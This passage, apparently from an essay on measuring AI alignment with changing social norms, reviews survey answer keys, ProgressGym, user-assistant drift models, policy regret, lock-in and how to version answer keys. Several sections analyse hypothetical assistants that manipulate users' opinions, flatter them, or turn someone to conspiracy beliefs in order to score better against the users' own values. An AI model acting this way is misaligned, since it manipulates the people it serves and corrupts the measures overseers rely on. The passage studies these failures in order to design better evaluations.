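The same problem arises within a country. Santurkar and colleagues found that the models of the time poorly represented the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons, and that training on human feedback had moved models towards the views of more liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. A model could therefore score well against the opinions of the whole public but badly against those of the retired people who use a particular product.

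### Which wave the models matched

To compare periods, Liu and colleagues used the 75 questions shared by waves 5, 6 and 7, which ran from about 2005 to 2022. Including wave 4 would have left only 48 questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both came closest to wave 7. The researchers suggest this is because the people who rate answers during training hold present-day views, and because recent opinions are easier to find online than old ones.

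The prompt makes the result less surprising. It asks for a distribution of answers based on the model's "understanding of how humans may respond", without specifying a country or year. Anyone asked that in 2025 would describe people in 2025. The test shows which period the models assume by default, but not whether they could describe opinion in 2006 if asked, or whether their advice to users reflects the same values.

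A bigger problem is the choice of countries. For each model, Liu and colleagues kept only countries where the model's wave 7 score was within 0.02 of the score the all-country average would get. This left six places for GPT-5 (Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay) and seven for DeepSeek-R1. Since the models scored below the average in most countries, the rule tends to pick places where a model did unusually well on wave 7. Some of that success will be luck and won't carry over to the other waves.

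Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model matches all three waves equally well overall. Lasting differences between countries' scores have a standard deviation of two points, and each country's score also varies from wave to wave with a standard deviation of one point. Even so, the tenth of countries with the highest wave 7 scores will average about 0.8 points more in wave 7 than in the other waves.

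The actual rule biases the results less than taking the top tenth would, because it also drops countries that a model matches too well. It excluded Germany for GPT-5, which beat the average there by at least two points, judging by the published scores. The bias is therefore probably smaller for GPT-5 than for DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues also found that the scores varied least in wave 7 and took this as a sign of better coverage, but choosing countries whose wave 7 results fell within a narrow band would also tend to reduce the variation.

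So the choice of countries favours the result, but it is unclear whether that choice fully explains it, because Liu and colleagues show the scores for each wave only in graphs. Models plausibly lean towards recent opinion, given their training data. A better test would use every country in all three waves, or select the countries using wave 5. If wave 7 still came first after a selection that favoured wave 5, chance would be a poor explanation.

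The "contemporary" opinion in this study is also getting old. Wave 7 covers 97,220 people interviewed between 2017 and 2022, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, so its earliest answers date from nine years ago. A final update in April 2024 added interviews from India in 2023, according to the European Values Study, a sister project. A wave spans too many years to serve as an as-of date, so the key should give the year of the interviews in each country.

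The World Values Survey (2025) began wave 8 in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand, and aims to cover more than 80 countries by the end of 2026. Fieldwork in Europe will continue into 2027, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025). No wave 8 dataset appears to be public yet. Once one is released, the answers could briefly serve as a temporal holdout, although models' training data may include news stories about changing attitudes.

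### Filling the years between surveys

The American General Social Survey has asked roughly 60% of its questions only once, which leaves many gaps in its record of public opinion. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, used a language model to estimate the missing answers, a task they call retrodiction. Their data cover 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions, with the answers to each question reduced to two options.

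The method predicts individual answers before it estimates public opinion. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, converts the text of a question into a list of numbers. During training, the system also learns a list for each respondent and a list for each year. A neural network combines the lists for a question, a respondent and a year into the probability that the respondent would have agreed with the statement that year. The estimate for the public is the average of these probabilities over all respondents, weighted to correct for who took part.

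To test the system, Kim and Lee hid every answer to a question in a given year and had it predict the result. About 51% of the estimates were within three percentage points of the true figure, and 74% were within five. The average error was 3.4 points for years between two surveys that had asked the question, 4.6 for years before the first and 4.9 for years after the last. For questions the system had never seen, only 17.5% of the estimates were within five points. An evaluator can reasonably use this method to fill in a missing year, but shouldn't use it to estimate answers to a question the system has never seen.

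A simple curve fitted to a question's past survey results is often good enough. Its average error was 3.0 points, against 3.8 for the language model system, but it works only for questions asked at least twice. When a question had exactly two earlier results, the language model system did better (4.7 points against 5.5). The language model system is therefore mainly useful for questions that surveys have rarely asked.

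Kim and Lee used a General Social Survey question on same-sex marriage that starts in 2006. Their estimates for earlier years show a gradual rise in support that closely follows polls by other organisations going back to 1992. They had no matching polls to check their estimates against for the 1970s and 1980s. The survey also asked about busing, the policy of sending Black and white children to schools in each other's districts, but dropped the question after 1996. Kim and Lee's estimate for 2019 came close to a Gallup poll from that year.

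Kim and Lee also checked how well real surveys agree. When the General Social Survey and another pollster asked the same question in the same year, their results differed by 11 points on average. For years without a General Social Survey result, the system's estimates differed from other pollsters' figures by 12 points. A language model matched the questions, so some pairs may not have been identical. Even so, an evaluator who takes one year's opinion from one pollster and the next year's from another could easily mistake a difference between pollsters for a change in public opinion.

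Scoring models against another model's estimates of public opinion is risky, because both may make the same mistakes. Suppose 60% of the public agrees with a statement, but the estimate is 66%. A model that also outputs 66% gets a perfect score, while one that outputs the true figure gets 0.94. If the estimating system and the higher-scoring model learned the same misconception from the same web pages, the evaluator is measuring how similar the two models are.

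If opinion moves by one point a year, a five-point error in the key is as large as five years of change in opinion. Kim and Lee's system also underestimated how much people within a group disagree. It was less accurate for racial minorities, people with less education and political independents, so a key made this way would be least reliable for the groups that models are most likely to misrepresent.

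Estimates can still show when a trend probably changed direction, which helps an evaluator decide when to pay for a new survey. If the evaluator includes estimates in the answer key, it should label them and publish the score with and without them. It should use only answers from real people to decide a close ranking.

### Following values and predicting them

Surveys go back less than a century. To study longer changes, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (*ProgressGym*, 2024) collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, laws and speeches dating from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two versions of the language model Llama 3 on text from that century. The models' answers to questions about right and wrong stand in for the views of people in each century.

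Each model answers 5,104 questions, and its answers produce a vector of 19 numbers. Five of these cover moral foundations such as fairness and loyalty, four cover worldviews from traditional to "integrated", and the rest cover moral rules such as not deceiving others. In one question, a student who has missed an assignment can either accept this or invent a family tragedy.

The experiment then moves through the centuries in order. At each step, the stand-in for that century states its preferences and a training method adjusts a separate AI model to them. Let hₙ be the value vector of century n's stand-in and aₙ that of the AI after its training on that century. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. One test scores how well the AI keeps up with current values:

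following score = Σₙ cos(hₙ, aₙ)

The other gives extra credit for resembling later centuries:

prediction score = Σₙ Σₘ max over k ≥ m of cos(hₖ, aₙ)

For each starting century m, this formula takes the AI's best match from that century onwards. A match with a late century can therefore count many times. Suppose there are three centuries, and an AI's similarities to them are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, from earliest to latest. The best matches are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 2.2. If the similarities come in the reverse order, the best match is 0.9 every time and the total is 2.7. (A third test lets the AI influence the simulated people in return.)

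Qiu and colleagues compared training an AI on the current century's preferences with training it on a forecast that extended the trend in earlier preferences. They tested both with DPO and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to predict what people prefer. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for an AI that kept its training from earlier centuries and the second is for one that started afresh each time. The forecasts are from the more elaborate of the two versions tested.

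| Method | Trained on | Following score | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Current values | 3.6 / 4.3 | 23.3 / 16.8 |
| RLHF | Forecast values | 2.6 / 6.8 | 18.1 / 29.5 |
| DPO | Current values | 7.0 / 6.9 | 31.7 / 31.3 |
| DPO | Forecast values | 6.7 / 6.6 | 30.1 / 29.8 |

With DPO, training on current values did slightly better on both tests, including the one designed to reward prediction. With RLHF, forecasting did best on both tests, including the one that only required keeping up. Qiu and colleagues suspect that forecasting was more stable. Training sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could no longer answer questions, and those rounds scored zero. Four rounds at 0.9 and four failures would give a following score of 3.6, so the low RLHF scores may be a poor measure of values.

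The researchers call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They give maximum scores of 8 for following and 45 for prediction, but summing the printed prediction formula over eight centuries would allow 64. It is therefore safer to use the scores to rank methods within a test than to treat them as percentages. The results also don't include a comparison with a model that never updates, which might score quite well because cosine similarity can stay high even when priorities change. For example, two groups that weight two values at 0.6 and 0.8, but in opposite orders, have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

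Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends and that their texts lack cultural diversity. Almost all the texts are in English. A modern language model cleaned them and put older passages into modern English, which may have removed some differences between periods. The 13th-century texts also come from the small minority of people who could write.

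*ProgressGym* remains useful for distinguishing two easily confused cases: an AI that follows opinion closely but always lags slightly behind it, and one that resembles future opinion but is out of step with its current users. The name also implies that later values are better. Qiu and colleagues say they take no position on the direction of moral progress, but a score that favours later centuries makes the same assumption.

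### Whether majority opinion should be the standard

Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that models should reflect contemporary opinion. The best argument for this is democratic, since nobody elected the evaluator and a survey at least gives everyone's view equal weight. Present opinion is also the easiest standard to check, and a user who wants to know how others will react to something needs today's norms.

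Santurkar and colleagues are more cautious. They describe their test as a probe and warn developers against optimising for it, because matching a group's views more closely isn't desirable if those views are racist. Matching the views of the whole American public exactly may not be desirable either.

An evaluator who uses the present-opinion standard has to change the answer key when the majority view changes. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to 53% in 2011 and 70% in 2021. An answer supporting recognition would therefore have been marked wrong in 1996 and right in 2011. Someone who thinks morality depends on social agreement can accept this, but anyone who thinks the majority was mistaken in 1996 or in 2021 has to reject the key for that year.

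Scoring against past commitments, such as a constitution or a treaty, avoids following every swing in public opinion. Legislatures usually debate these texts for longer than a respondent thinks about a survey question, and people adopt them partly to restrain themselves in a panic. They are also harder for an AI to shift than public opinion. But they need interpreting, and interpretations can change. In 1972, the US Supreme Court dismissed a claim that the Constitution protected same-sex marriage. In 2015, it upheld such a claim under the same Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868. An evaluator writing an answer key from the amendment in 1996 would probably have followed the 1972 decision, and the key would then have been out of date by 2015.

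Another option is to score models against the opinion people are heading towards. Qiu and colleagues argue that models trained on present values could entrench moral blind spots, and that a model that anticipated changes like the abolition of slavery could help avoid this. Simple forecasting would have worked fairly well for same-sex marriage. Gallup found 42% support in 2004, and a straight line drawn from its 1996 figure through its 2004 figure predicts 68% for 2018. The actual figure that year was 67%.

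The death penalty is a harder case. Gallup recorded a fall in American support from 68% in 1953 to 42% in 1966, or two points a year. Extending that trend would have predicted no support by 1987, but support rose to 80% in 1994. An evaluator who had scored models against the forecast would have held them to a consensus that never formed. Unpopular policies can also stay unpopular. Kim and Lee's estimates suggest that opposition to busing was broadly stable for decades after the early 1990s.

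Even a perfect forecast wouldn't show that the future majority is right. Some people therefore prefer reflective opinion, or what people would think with good information and time to discuss it. This has a better claim to authority than a forecast because it corrects for ignorance and haste. Citizens' assemblies can roughly measure it. In 2013, 79% of Ireland's Constitutional Convention, made up mostly of randomly chosen citizens, voted to recommend same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. But polls had shown majority support before the convention met, so this case doesn't show that deliberation can anticipate a reversal. Assemblies are also too slow and expensive to cover hundreds of test questions, and simulating the deliberation with a language model would bring back the problem of using models to grade models.

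The remaining position is that some principles should hold whatever the public thinks. Slavery is the strongest case for it. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries, and a key that followed opinion would have marked it as acceptable. A principle of equal human worth would have given the right answer throughout, provided that the evaluator chose that principle and applied it to everyone. That would have been hard for someone writing a key in 1750, when educated people also defended slavery on principle. In 1996, opponents of same-sex marriage appealed to principle as readily as its supporters did. On a contested question, the principle an evaluator chooses may simply be their own opinion. The position works best for a short list of prohibitions that people with very different views can accept, such as the one on helping to make nerve agents.

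Evaluators can avoid much of this dispute by not asking the model to take sides. They can ask, for example, what most Americans thought about same-sex marriage in 1996. A survey can answer that question, and the answer stays correct even if opinion later changes. Evaluators can also ask for the best arguments on each side and have people who hold each view judge whether the model represented it fairly. If the test requires the model to say what is right, evaluators have to choose one of these standards and defend it. Their report should name the standard and show how many answers would change under another.

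## Scoring an AI that influences the norm it is judged by

In the cases so far, the norm has changed for reasons unrelated to the AI. But an assistant that people consult every day can change what they think. If it is scored against an answer key that is updated to match its users' opinions, it may then score better for having changed them.

Suppose 40% of an assistant's users favour answer A to a contested question and 60% favour B. Every six months an evaluator surveys the users and treats the majority view as correct. The assistant always argues for A, so the evaluator marks it wrong in January. By July the assistant has persuaded enough users that 70% favour A, and the evaluator marks the same answer correct. An assistant can also raise its score by preventing users from changing their minds. If most users favoured A and would have moved to B on their own, an assistant that talked them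 out of it would always be marked correct, because the majority view would never change.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two experiments that found influence of this kind. In one, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In the other, brief conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average for at least two months. Most people would welcome the second effect, so an evaluator can't treat all influence as a fault.

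### Users and assistants that fall behind together

Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of assistants that learn their users' values and influence them in return. Each user has a personal assistant, and three lists of numbers describe their situation:

- V, the values the user holds now
- M, the assistant's estimate of those values
- E, the values that would serve the user best in present conditions, which the paper calls the environment

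At each step the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the user's current values:

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

The user's values change for several reasons at once:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)] + social influence + random exploration

Here λ is the assistant's updating rate, w is the rate at which the user learns from experience, and α is the strength of the assistant's pull on the user. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but says this use of the term may not be standard. M is a running average of the user's past values, so the assistant pulls the user back towards them.

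Now let E move at a constant speed v, and leave out social influence and exploration. The system settles into a pattern in which V and M also move at speed v, each some distance behind. M moves at speed v only if λ(V − M) = v, so:

V − M = v/λ

V moves at speed v only if w(E − V) − α(V − M) = v. Substituting v/λ for V − M gives:

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Both results agree with the paper's own derivation, which measures the second gap in the opposite direction.

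Suppose v = 0.01, λ = 0.05 and w = 0.1. Raising the pull from 0 to 0.1 leaves the gap between user and assistant at 0.2 but triples the gap between environment and user, from 0.1 to 0.3. An evaluator who compared each assistant with its current users would give the assistants with and without pull the same score.

Usage figures wouldn't reveal the harm either. In the model, a user delegates a task with probability exp(−γ(V − M)²), which depends only on how well the assistant matches the user. At the paper's default of γ = 5, users delegate 82% of tasks to either assistant. The benefit from a task is exp(−2 × distance²), where distance is measured from E. The assistant acts on M, which is even further from E than V is, so the average benefit falls from 0.86 to 0.65 (the maximum is 1) while people delegate as much as before. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In an extension of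 the model, flattery deepens the trap because users underestimate how outdated the assistant's picture of them has become.

The score can even improve for a while. If a developer raises the pull from 0 to 0.1 once the system has settled, the users move back towards their old values and the assistant catches up with them. Within ten steps the gap between users and assistant shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.13, while the users' distance from the environment nearly doubles. The gap between users and assistant then slowly returns to 0.2. An evaluator who tested the product soon after the change would report better alignment.

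Comparing an assistant with its current users can't detect the pull, but it does reward faster updating. With λ = 0.5 and the same pull of 0.1, the two gaps are only 0.02 and 0.12.

### Fixed and adaptive alignment

The paper's simulations used 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with 40 values relevant to the whole society and 20 to local groups. Under steady drift, a stronger pull left users further behind and worse off. After the environment suddenly shifted by 0.8, a stronger pull also made users take longer to regain 90% of their previous benefit. Recovery was especially slow when the pull was above 0.25 and the updating rate was below 0.1.

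In a smaller experiment, the environment jumped by 1.5 at step 30. A population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly. One with a pull of 0.5 remained far behind and kept using its assistants heavily, and Tomašev and colleagues describe it as trapped. But the run lasted only 150 steps, and their stability proof shows that the effect of a single shock always fades, so the stronger pull seriously delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. With the default settings, about 37% of the initial gap would remain 120 steps after the shock at a pull of 0.5, compared with 6% at 0.1.

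The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the pull weakens when the user is far from E and returns to normal once the user has caught up. In a simulated shock, a fixed pull of 0.8 kept users at their old values, while the adaptive pull let them move away from those values. Weakening the pull alone was not enough, because M stayed near the old values and drew users back when the pull returned to normal. Raising λ at the same time largely prevented this.

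The adaptive rule is difficult to apply because it requires knowing the distance between V and E. The researchers chose E themselves, but a developer who could measure E in real life would already have a better baseline than users' current opinions. The paper acknowledges that a real system would have to rely on proxies.

The model's assumptions also make it unsurprising that any constant pull leaves users worse off, since M always trails V and the assistant never gives the user new information about E. We can therefore conclude little from the proof about an assistant that is better informed than its user. And moving toward E is not always right. If a society were turning against human rights, an assistant that anchored people to their earlier values might protect them, as Tomašev and colleagues point out.

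In reality, people's values also shape the environment, since institutions respond to public opinion. In an extension of the model, E moves towards the average user's values at a rate κ, so its speed falls from v to:

v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

With κ = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, E moves at 0.005 per step without a pull and at 0.0025 with a pull of 0.1. The gap between user and assistant is this speed divided by λ, so it falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The assistant that halved the pace of social change would therefore score better against its current users. Even a comparison with E would understate the effect. Because E has slowed too, the users' distance from E rises only from 0.05 to 0.075.

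### Choosing another version of the user

An evaluator who distrusts users' current values can look for a version of those values that the AI hasn't affected. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of choosing which values to use. Their framework gives a person a separate reward function for each state of mind, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another. Their introductory example is Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some.

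In another of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first round −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later round +100. Over ten rounds, his ratings total 800. Scoring the AI by Bob's values at each moment makes converting him the best strategy in any run longer than two rounds. Scoring the whole period by his final values is even worse, because it ignores his original objection.

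**Initial values.** The evaluator could record Bob's values before he meets the AI and always score the AI against them. This removes the reward for converting him. But if he had started as a believer, the AI would score best by keeping him one, and by drawing him back if he changed his mind. A therapy chatbot judged this way could encourage the unhealthy thoughts a patient arrived with.

Scoring an AI by a person's initial values can also reward it for changing that person. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI scored by that ambition would do best by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however unhappy he became.

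**Values without the AI.** People's values change anyway, so the evaluator could use the values they would have reached if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues use the same comparison to define influence, saying that an AI influences someone if it changes the probabilities of that person's future reward functions. This baseline allows for natural change without crediting the AI for changes it caused. But it also means judging a good tutor by the values the student would have had without one. It doesn't help Derek either, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI.

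A stricter version requires the AI to leave the person's development exactly as it would have been. In most of the paper's examples, only an AI that does nothing can meet that requirement.

**Values endorsed on reflection.** Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the aim should be to govern how AI affects people's preferences over time, so that the resulting values are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. This is the most attractive of the three baselines because an evaluator using it could approve of the tutor and reject the propagandist, but it is also the hardest to measure. Bob will probably endorse his new beliefs if someone asks him after his conversion, and an evaluator who overrules him has to defend some other standard. Even then, as Carroll and colleagues show, an AI that pursues the approved values can change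 the person so that they no longer hold those values.

Evaluators can ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept, then show them afterwards how their views changed and ask whether they approve. Approval at both points is better evidence than approval at only one. A genuine change of heart could still fail this test, because the person might have objected beforehand.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that permits using an AI only if it does at least as well as no AI by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. Bob wants opposite things in his two states of mind, so only inaction satisfies the rule. The rule may be more useful for reporting than for training. An evaluator can score the AI under each version of the user's values and identify the items on which the scores differ.

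### Policy regret

The regret measures used with a moving key have the same flaw, because they compare the AI with other answers while holding the sequence of norms fixed. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that this makes little sense when the environment reacts to the learner. The comparator gets the losses it would incur if it gave different answers but everyone still responded to the original ones. The paper's alternative, policy regret, compares the learner's losses with those it would have incurred if it had behaved differently from the start and the environment had reacted to that behavior.

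Let fₜ be the loss in round t, which can depend on every action so far. For a comparator that repeats one action y:

Ordinary regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

Suppose an assistant can give sensational or careful answers. Users who trust it give a sensational answer a loss of 0 and a careful one a loss of 0.2. After a month of sensational answers, however, they are so disillusioned that they give anything it says the following month a loss of 1. Over a year, the results are:

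| Behaviour all year | Total loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 11 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Careful | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

The sensational assistant scores better on ordinary regret. Its users are disillusioned from the second month on, so careful answers in those months would have done no better. The careful assistant scores worse because it is compared with one that is sensational every month without losing anyone's trust. Policy regret reverses the ranking. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) considers whether low policy regret guarantees low ordinary regret, and in this example it doesn't.

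Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret in every possible environment. Their proof uses an environment that permanently penalizes one particular first action. A learner that happens to choose that action can never recover, but its ordinary regret stays at zero because every later action is equally bad.

A learner can achieve low policy regret if only the last m rounds affect the environment. It repeats each action in a batch longer than m, so that the effects of earlier actions wear off before the batch ends. This turns an ordinary regret bound of order √T over T rounds into a policy regret bound of order T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the bound rises from 100 to about 464. An evaluator comparing two styles of assistant on the same users would need to keep each style long enough for the effects of the other to wear off. Since the effect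 on conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months, switching weekly would mix the effects of the two styles.

Policy regret still depends on who determines the loss. If the loss comes from Bob's own ratings, converting him produces a lower loss than leaving him alone, so the AI that converts him has no policy regret. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the AI's behaviour with alternatives, using a standard that the AI hasn't changed.

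### Tests of mutual influence and lock-in

*ProgressGym* uses language models trained on historical texts as stand-ins for people of each century. In one of its tests, the AI influences a simulated population. At each step, Qiu and colleagues train the AI on the preferences of the current century's stand-in. They train the simulated population on answers from the next century's stand-in, to represent the course of history, and then on the AI's answers. The score measures how closely the population, rather than the AI, comes to resemble later centuries.

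With DPO, the AI trained on current values scored 36.7, the one trained on a simple forecast scored 36.5, and the one trained on a more elaborate forecast scored 39.0. With RLHF, the AI trained on current values scored 38.6, while training on either kind of forecast damaged the model too badly for the run to finish. These differences are small, and the results don't include a run in which history alone influenced the population, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the AIs helped or hindered.

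In the printed procedure, the AI also learns from the historical stand-in at every step, instead of from the population it has influenced. If the code does the same, the test leaves out half of the feedback loop it was meant to study.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop. Lock-in means that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. In the paper's mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations and from an AI that combines everyone's beliefs. They treat the AI as an independent source, although it has learned partly from them, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

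If there are n users, the AI gives each user's belief a weight of a, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of b, the group is certain to settle on a false answer when:

n × a × b > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But the danger depends heavily on how the AI combines beliefs. If it averages them, so that a = 1/n, the condition becomes b > 1, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI more than their own judgement.

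The paper also describes a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their views. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. Real people might converge less, because the same language model played both the people and the authority, and no new evidence came from outside.

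Evidence from real users is suggestive at best. Qiu, He and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year and measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. Over the whole year, though, diversity fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. An update can also change what people use a chatbot for, which could itself affect diversity. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised trials.

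### Estimating the missing baseline with a control group

A randomised trial can estimate the values people would have held without the AI. Suppose an evaluator recruits 1,000 people who don't use the assistant and gives a random half of them access. In January, 40% of each group favour answer A. By July, 70% of those with access favour it, compared with 45% of the rest. This suggests that opinion would have moved five points anyway and that the assistant added 25, with a standard error of about three points. An evaluator with data only on the assistant's users would have seen a 30-point change and couldn't have told how much of it the assistant caused.

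The evaluator now has two answer keys for July. A is correct according to the majority of users but incorrect according to the majority of the control group. Reporting both scores shows how much of the assistant's apparent alignment depends on its own influence.

In Tomašev and colleagues' basic model, a control group would trail the environment by 0.1 and the assistant's users by 0.3. The difference, vα/(wλ) = 0.2, is the harm that a comparison with current users missed. The evaluator can measure it without knowing where E is.

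The result depends on what the control group does instead of using the assistant. Its members might search the web, ask a friend or use a competitor's product, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. A third group could use an assistant instructed to set out the arguments evenly. Comparing this group with people who use the ordinary assistant would help separate the effect of the ordinary assistant's slant from the effect of using any assistant. For researchers outside the AI companies, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggests a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies at random.

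The surveys can also affect the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that making a choice can strengthen the preference behind it. Giving both groups the same surveys removes much of this effect from the comparison, but the control group's answers may still differ from those of people who were never surveyed. Surveying an extra group only in July would help check for this difference.

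A trial can't supply a counterfactual key for one person, because nobody can observe the same user both with and without the assistant. It estimates averages, and overall support may not change if the assistant pushes half its users towards A and the other half towards B. The evaluator should therefore also compare the spread of opinion in the two groups. A difference between the groups doesn't show whether the influence was good. Judging that still requires one of the contested standards, such as reflective endorsement.

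The method gets weaker as use spreads, because people in the control group talk to users, read text that AI helped to write, and live under institutions that respond to users' opinions. In the extended model, where E follows public opinion, the same numbers as before would keep a small control group in a society full of AI users a constant 0.05 ahead of them. But in a society without the assistants, E would move twice as fast and would be 0.25 further along after 100 steps. Comparing users with the control group wouldn't detect that gap, because both live in the slower society.

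Randomly assigning whole towns or schools would capture more of the effect, although towns still share national news and laws. Once almost everyone uses an assistant, those who don't are likely to be unusual in other ways, which makes them a poor control group. The evaluator then has to extrapolate from surveys taken before the assistants arrived. Such a forecast can be badly wrong, as the reversal in American opinion on the death penalty showed, so it is better to start the trial before a new kind of assistant is widely used.

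## Revising the answer key and keeping scores comparable

Whichever baseline evaluators choose, they will need to revise the answer key as the norm changes. To tell whether a score changed because of the revision or because the model changed, they need records from before the revision.

Each revision should therefore be a new version of the key, stored with the old ones, with its release date, its as-of date and the reason for every changed answer. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models, as a good example. Each test has a version number, and when a change would make new scores incomparable with old ones, contributors raise the number and log the date and reason.

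The evaluator should also save the full text of every model's answers so that they can be re-marked against a revised answer key. If the evaluator adds or rewords questions, the old models have to be run again on those questions, and some may no longer be available.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI systems' time horizons (the length of task a system completes half the time), had this problem when it revised its test in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, but re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with earlier results, partly because some were no longer public. GPT-5's time horizon was about 26 times that of the original GPT-4 on the old set of tasks and about 61 times on the new set. Dividing GPT-5's new result by GPT-4's old one gives 40, which is wrong for both versions. METR still publishes both sets of results, with the raw data, on its *Task-Completion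 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page.

### The two-by-two comparison

Suppose an evaluator has 100 yes-or-no questions about a city's housing rules, an old and a new model, and an old and a new answer key. Marking both models' answers against both keys gives four scores.

| | Old key | New key |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 68 |
| New model | 76 | 84 |

The published score rises from 80 to 84. How much of that increase is due to the model depends on which change the evaluator makes first.

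| Order | Model's contribution | Key's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, then key | 76 − 80 = −4 | 84 − 76 = +8 | +4 |
| Key first, then model | 84 − 68 = +16 | 68 − 80 = −12 | +4 |
| Average | +6 | −2 | +4 |

The two orders give different results because the model and the key interact. The revision raises the new model's score and lowers the old model's, and the interaction is 84 − 76 − 68 + 80 = 20 points. As *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) explains for the general case, each order assigns the whole interaction to one of the two factors, which here is the one that changes second.

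Separating the changed items from the rest shows what happened. Suppose the correct answer reversed on 20 of the 100 items.

| | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 unchanged items | 64 | 70 | +6 |
| 20 changed items, old key | 16 | 6 | −10 |
| 20 changed items, new key | 4 | 14 | +10 |

The new model does better on the unchanged items and has learned many of the new rules. Answers that follow the new rules lower its score under the old key (6 − 10 = −4) and raise it under the new key (6 + 10 = +16), so the −4 isn't a sign that the model got worse.

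The average of +6 is exactly the improvement on the unchanged items. This is true whenever yes-or-no answers reverse, because each gain on one key is a loss on the other and they cancel out. The average therefore leaves out everything the new model learned about the changes, which may be what the evaluator most wanted to know. (With more than two possible answers the cancellation is only partial, since a model can be wrong on both keys.)

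The evaluator should therefore publish both orders. Another old model might score 80 and 78 on the two keys, and its successor 86 and 84. The averages are again +6 and −2, but here the new model gained six points on each key and made no net progress on the changed rules. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) objects to averaging for a similar reason. In its comparisons of two groups, the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion, and an average hides this.

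If the judge has changed as well, there are three factors and six possible orders. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the standard solution, the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over all the orders. It requires eight scores, one for each combination of old or new model, key and judge. If the models' answers were saved, they only need more marking, but it is simpler not to change everything at once. METR switched to new testing software when it revised its tasks, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. It concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the change.

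### Anchor items

An anchor item keeps the same wording and correct answer through every revision. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that test designers can link two versions of a test through shared items or shared test-takers. The two-by-two comparison uses shared test-takers, since both models are scored against both keys. If a revision adds new questions and the old model is no longer available, anchor items may be the only link left.

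The 80 unchanged housing questions could all be anchors, but those that every model gets right would be less useful because they can't show improvement. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only the items that at least one model in a reference panel passes between 20% and 80% of the time, then uses them to set a difficulty scale for new items. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) also discards anchors whose statistical estimates haven't settled in either of the periods being linked.

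Neither filter checks whether the norm has changed, so somebody has to look up the rule behind each anchor at every revision. If the rule has changed, the evaluator should drop the anchor and recalculate the earlier anchor scores without it.

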